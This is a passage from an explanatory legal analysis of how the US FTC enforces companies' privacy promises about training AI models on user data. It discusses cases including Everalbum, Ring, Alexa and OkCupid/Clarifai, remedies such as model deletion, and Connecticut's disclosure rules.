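A clause reserving the right to change a policy is a weak defence if few people read it. The right to change the policy also doesn't obviously include a right to apply the new version to old notes. If it did, "never" would mean only "until we change our minds", and the company would be using fine print to take back its main promise. A later Eleventh Circuit ruling lends this view some support, although it concerned hidden fees, not data. According to GALA's *FTC Wins Eleventh Circuit Ruling Over Hidden Fees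 and Deceptive Marketing*, the judges agreed that enrolling customers in fees without clear disclosure, while relying on dense terms, can break the law. A reservation clause is therefore probably a poor defence against a prominent promise, though it is more useful to a company that promised little.

### Injury from training

In all three privacy cases, the alleged injury came from information reaching someone else. Marketers could call Gateway's customers, and companies that obtained 1Health's data might have misused it. Facebook's changes could reveal someone's political views or sexual orientation to an employer. If the note-taking company trains a model on its own computers and no outsider ever sees a note, it is much harder to say who has been hurt. The company could cite the 2009 report, in which staff thought that advertising based on data a website did not share raised fewer privacy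 concerns.

The FTC could answer that a model may repeat parts of its training data to strangers. That would be a serious injury, but the agency would need evidence that this particular model was likely to do it. It could also cite Orkin, where the Commission counted the "intangible loss of the certainty of the fixed price term" as part of the injury. Users of the app have similarly lost the confidentiality they were promised. In Orkin, though, customers also paid millions of dollars in extra fees. The comparison works best for a paid app, because subscribers who chose it for its privacy got less than they paid for. Each loss might be small, but many subscribers could be affected.

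The benefits of training also count. Orkin's customers got nothing extra for the higher fee, so there was no benefit to weigh against the harm. A model trained on people's notes, however, might make the app better for everyone. The FTC could reply that the company should have asked first and trained only on the notes of those who agreed, though those notes may be too few to build a good model.

The FTC's position does extend beyond sharing. In 2014 it warned Facebook and WhatsApp that WhatsApp's privacy promises would still apply after a takeover. According to a summary on infoDOCKET, the companies would need affirmative consent before materially changing how they used data they had already collected from WhatsApp's subscribers. That wording would cover training inside the company, but it comes from a warning letter and does not identify the injury that an unfairness charge would require.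 If a company has made an explicit promise about training, the FTC can avoid this problem by charging deception, which has no separate injury test. Otherwise, the agency may have to rely on unfairness, a theory that is weakest when the training is purely internal.

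## How the FTC enforces privacy promises about training data

The FTC has made companies destroy AI models built from users' data, but by early December 2026 it did not appear to have announced a case against any company for rewriting its terms to allow training. The closest cases involve companies that handled users' photos, videos or voice recordings differently than they had said they would. A company that breaks such a promise for the first time usually pays no fine, but it may have to destroy the model built from the data.

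### From investigation to settlement

An FTC investigation normally starts in private. In consumer protection cases, the agency can issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over documents, testify or answer questions in writing. Written answers are especially useful in a dispute about training because outsiders can't see which files went into a model. A company may ask the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and a company that disobeys the court's order risks penalties for contempt.

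The commissioners can issue a complaint once they have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. A complaint is only an accusation, and Gateway, 1Health and Facebook all settled instead of contesting theirs. A company that settles accepts binding conditions in a consent order, usually without admitting wrongdoing, and gives up its right to challenge them in court. The FTC then takes public comments, normally for 30 days, before deciding whether to make the order final.

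A company that fights the charges goes before an administrative law judge inside the agency, then the commissioners. It can then appeal to a federal appeals court, as Orkin did. The FTC can also bypass its own tribunal and ask a federal court for an injunction.

### Why a first violation rarely brings a fine

The FTC normally can't get civil penalties for unfair or deceptive advertising alone, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's blog post *What Can You Buy for $51,744*. It can get them if the company violates an FTC rule or a consent order. The maximum for breaching a final order is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), and a federal court sets the actual amount. If the company keeps disobeying the order, each day counts as a separate violation, according to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*.

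Suppose a company is under an order to get consent before training on users' notes, and it trains on 10,000 people's notes without asking. If a judge counted each person as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $531 million. Without the order, the company would normally face no civil penalty under Section 5 for doing the same thing. In 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million over charges that it had broken a 2011 order by targeting ads with phone numbers and email addresses it had collected for account security.

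It has also become harder for the FTC to get refunds for consumers. In its 2021 *AMG* ruling, the Supreme Court stopped the agency from obtaining them under the provision that lets it sue directly for an injunction. The FTC can still seek redress after winning an administrative order, but it must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". It might well fail to show this if the company's lawyers had advised that an old clause already covered training.

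### Everalbum

For a first offence, the most expensive demand the FTC can make may be that a company delete its model. The clearest example is Everalbum, the photo app company in the January post.

About 12 million people worldwide had installed Everalbum's app, Ever. In February 2017 the company added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. It switched the feature on for every mobile user and gave them no way to turn it off. From July 2018 a help page told users that by turning on face recognition they were "letting us know that it's ok" to use their facial data. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, this was misleading because users outside Texas, Illinois, Washington state and the European Union had no choice until April 2019.

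Meanwhile, Everalbum was using people's photos to develop its own face recognition technology. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it built four datasets by combining millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public collections. It tested and discarded the technology from the first two datasets, and submitted the technology from the third to a federal institute for accuracy testing. It used the technology from the fourth in the app and in products that customers of its business brand, Paravision, could use for security and payments.

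The FTC charged Everalbum on two counts, one for the misleading help page and one for breaking a promise to delete people's photos when they deactivated their accounts. Neither count alleged unlawful training. But the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in 2021, required the company to destroy every model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with app users' biometric data. The company had 90 days to do so and had to confirm the destruction under oath.

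That definition covered even the technology from the fourth dataset, for which Everalbum had used only the photos of people who had turned on face recognition. Everalbum had asked those people in a pop-up whether they wanted the app to create albums of them and their friends, but not whether they wanted to help build a security product.

The order also requires Everalbum to get affirmative express consent before it trains face recognition models on users' biometric data. The company must explain, outside its privacy policy and terms of use, what it will do with the data.

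Everalbum had already used the photos to improve its technology, so deleting only the photos would have left the company with much of their value. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*. He called this a "course correction" because the Commission had previously let violators keep algorithms derived from ill-gotten data. A 2019 order against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica was an exception because it also covered algorithms, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*.

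Model deletion would be a much harsher remedy against the developer of a large chatbot. Everalbum lost specialised technology built from a few datasets. A general language model may draw on thousands of sources, and under the words "in whole or in part", its developer would have to delete the entire model if one of those sources was tainted, and might have to retrain it from scratch. That severity perhaps makes the remedy less likely, since commissioners or a judge might hesitate to destroy a widely used product over a small share of its training data. Everalbum also accepted the remedy in a settlement, so its case doesn't establish that a court would impose it.

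### Ring and Alexa

In May 2023 the FTC announced settlements involving two Amazon products, and staff linked to both in the January post. The FTC alleged that Ring, which sells home security cameras, let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and used the videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring had relied on general wording in its terms about improving and developing its products. Companies that rely on an old "improving our services" clause to train on user data therefore risk a similar allegation. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds and to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

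In the Alexa case, Amazon had assured users, including parents, that they could delete the voice assistant's recordings. The government alleged that Amazon kept some of the data for years anyway and used it to improve Alexa. Amazon agreed to delete certain children's data and to stop creating or improving products with information that people had asked it to delete. It also paid a $25 million civil penalty. The FTC could get a penalty for a first offence because the case involved a children's privacy rule as well as Section 5.

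### OkCupid and Clarifai

On March 30, 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas over a data transfer more than eleven years earlier. In its 2014 privacy policy, OkCupid said it shared personal information only with service providers, business partners and related companies, or when the law required it. It also said it would tell users and let them opt out before sharing their information with anyone else.

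In September 2014 the head of Clarifai, a facial recognition company, emailed one of OkCupid's founders to ask for photos. OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data", he wrote, according to court documents cited in The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. OkCupid, whose founders had invested in Clarifai, gave the company access to nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location data. The FTC alleged in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* that Clarifai paid nothing, provided no services and signed no agreement limiting what it could do with the data.

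The FTC also alleged a long cover-up. When the New York Times was preparing a story about Clarifai's use of the photos, executives at Match and OkCupid drafted a statement that obscured what had happened. OkCupid told users who asked that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was "false". The FTC had to go to court to make OkCupid comply with its investigative demand. The concealment may also have mattered legally. The FTC can sue directly only if it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and the transfer had happened long before.

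The FTC's only charge was deception. The agency did not have to prove what Clarifai had done with the photos, because OkCupid had broken its promise by handing them over. In the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid and Match neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but agreed not to misrepresent how they collect, use, share or delete personal information. They also agreed to keep certain records and report some corporate changes for ten years.

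The FTC described the ban as permanent, but the order expires after 20 years. It applies only to OkCupid and any dating service that succeeds it, so it does not cover what Match says about Tinder. It requires no payment or deletion. A judge had to sign the order before it took effect, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in mid-April 2026. Because it is a court order rather than a Commission order, the court would handle any breach and could hold the companies in contempt.

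Clarifai deleted the data anyway. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that the company certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the photos. On April 16, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them, but it did not say how long it had used those models. Trahan called the deletion a step in the right direction but said the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place".

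Her criticism is fair with respect to the order itself, though the FTC could not have fined the companies for this kind of first offence. To get a deletion order against Clarifai, the FTC would also have needed a case against it, and the agency did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. The Next Web says this is because Clarifai merely received the data, but a better explanation may be that OkCupid, not Clarifai, had made the promise to users.

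OkCupid's conduct differed from what FTC staff described in the February post because the company broke its policy without rewriting it. The case would have tested the February warning if OkCupid had first quietly edited the policy to allow transfers to AI companies, then handed over photos that users had uploaded under the old version. The complaint also treats the sharing as the offence and doesn't mention training.

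### Why there may be no case over rewritten terms

FTC investigations are usually confidential, so the agency could be investigating rewritten terms now. But it has had easier AI cases to bring. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an "active listening" marketing service that supposedly used AI. Such false claims are straightforward deception, while a case over rewritten terms might depend on the disputed idea that a company injures people by training on their data internally. Public anger may also have removed some obvious targets, since Zoom gave up its disputed permission within a week and Meta paused its new terms before they took effect.

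A dispute over an existing order could affect training sooner. X (formerly Twitter) asked the FTC on May 15, 2026, to set aside or modify the agency's 2022 order, which requires the company to report regularly to the FTC. X argues that the order blocks its AI work, although the chatbot Grok trains on US users' posts by default, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026).

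The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the request. Budington (2026) argues in *EFF and Allies* that changing its name should not free X from its obligations. Three senators also told the FTC that X had not come close to showing that the order was obsolete or unfair (MediaPost, *Senators Urge FTC To Reject Musk Bid To Cancel Ad-Targeting Snafu Order*, 2026). If the FTC scrapped the order and X later broke a promise about training, that would probably count as a first offence, with no fine.

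### The change of leadership

The FTC removed more than 300 business guidance posts from its website in March 2025, before it took down the AI posts later that year. It has also rescinded a Biden-era policy that required health apps to tell users about breaches of their medical data, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*. But the February 2024 warning about training data was still on the FTC's site at the end of May 2026, and the January 2024 warning was still there in July 2026.

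The FTC's new leadership has kept the basic idea behind the warnings. Christopher Mufarrige, the director of its consumer protection bureau, said when he announced the OkCupid settlement, "The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make." This fits the January post well. It is less clear that he would endorse the February post, because a company that rewrites its policy before using the data can claim that it broke no promise.

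In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the agency should withdraw it because the government should not decide what is true.

### Connecticut's rules

Connecticut now has binding rules on matters that FTC staff only warned about. Since July 2026, its privacy law has required covered companies to disclose in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models, a duty that Section 5 does not contain.

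Connecticut's law also requires a company that makes a material retroactive change to notify the people affected and give them a reasonable opportunity to withdraw consent to materially different uses of data it already holds. This is weaker than the opt-in the FTC obtained from Gateway and 1Health, but it applies to every company the law covers.

The FTC has been hostile to some state AI laws. It warned in its proposed policy statement that companies may deceive consumers if they alter a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and elsewhere, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. That warning should not affect Connecticut's training disclosure requirement, which doesn't make companies change any outputs.

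### If nobody reads the terms

A disclosure in a privacy notice helps only if people read it, and few do. The FTC's warnings about quiet changes have the same limitation, because most users would click past new terms even if a company announced them prominently.

The objection is strongest against notice that offers no real choice, and weaker against the kind required by the Everalbum order, which must be separate from the terms and ask for a decision. When Everalbum asked users about face recognition in a pop-up, about 25 percent of the roughly 300,000 who made a selection turned it off. In the small survey of chatbot users that Tao and colleagues cite, only 7 percent had opted out of training. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Everalbum asked about sorting photos and its figure leaves out people who ignored the question. Still, they suggest that some people who never search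 for a privacy setting will refuse when a company asks them directly.

Written terms can also protect people who never read them, as long as somebody does. One technology site's report on Zoom's terms started a backlash that led the company to change them for every customer. But this works only when the terms describe what the company actually does. A user who read all of OkCupid's policy in 2014 would have had no way of knowing that Clarifai had their photos.
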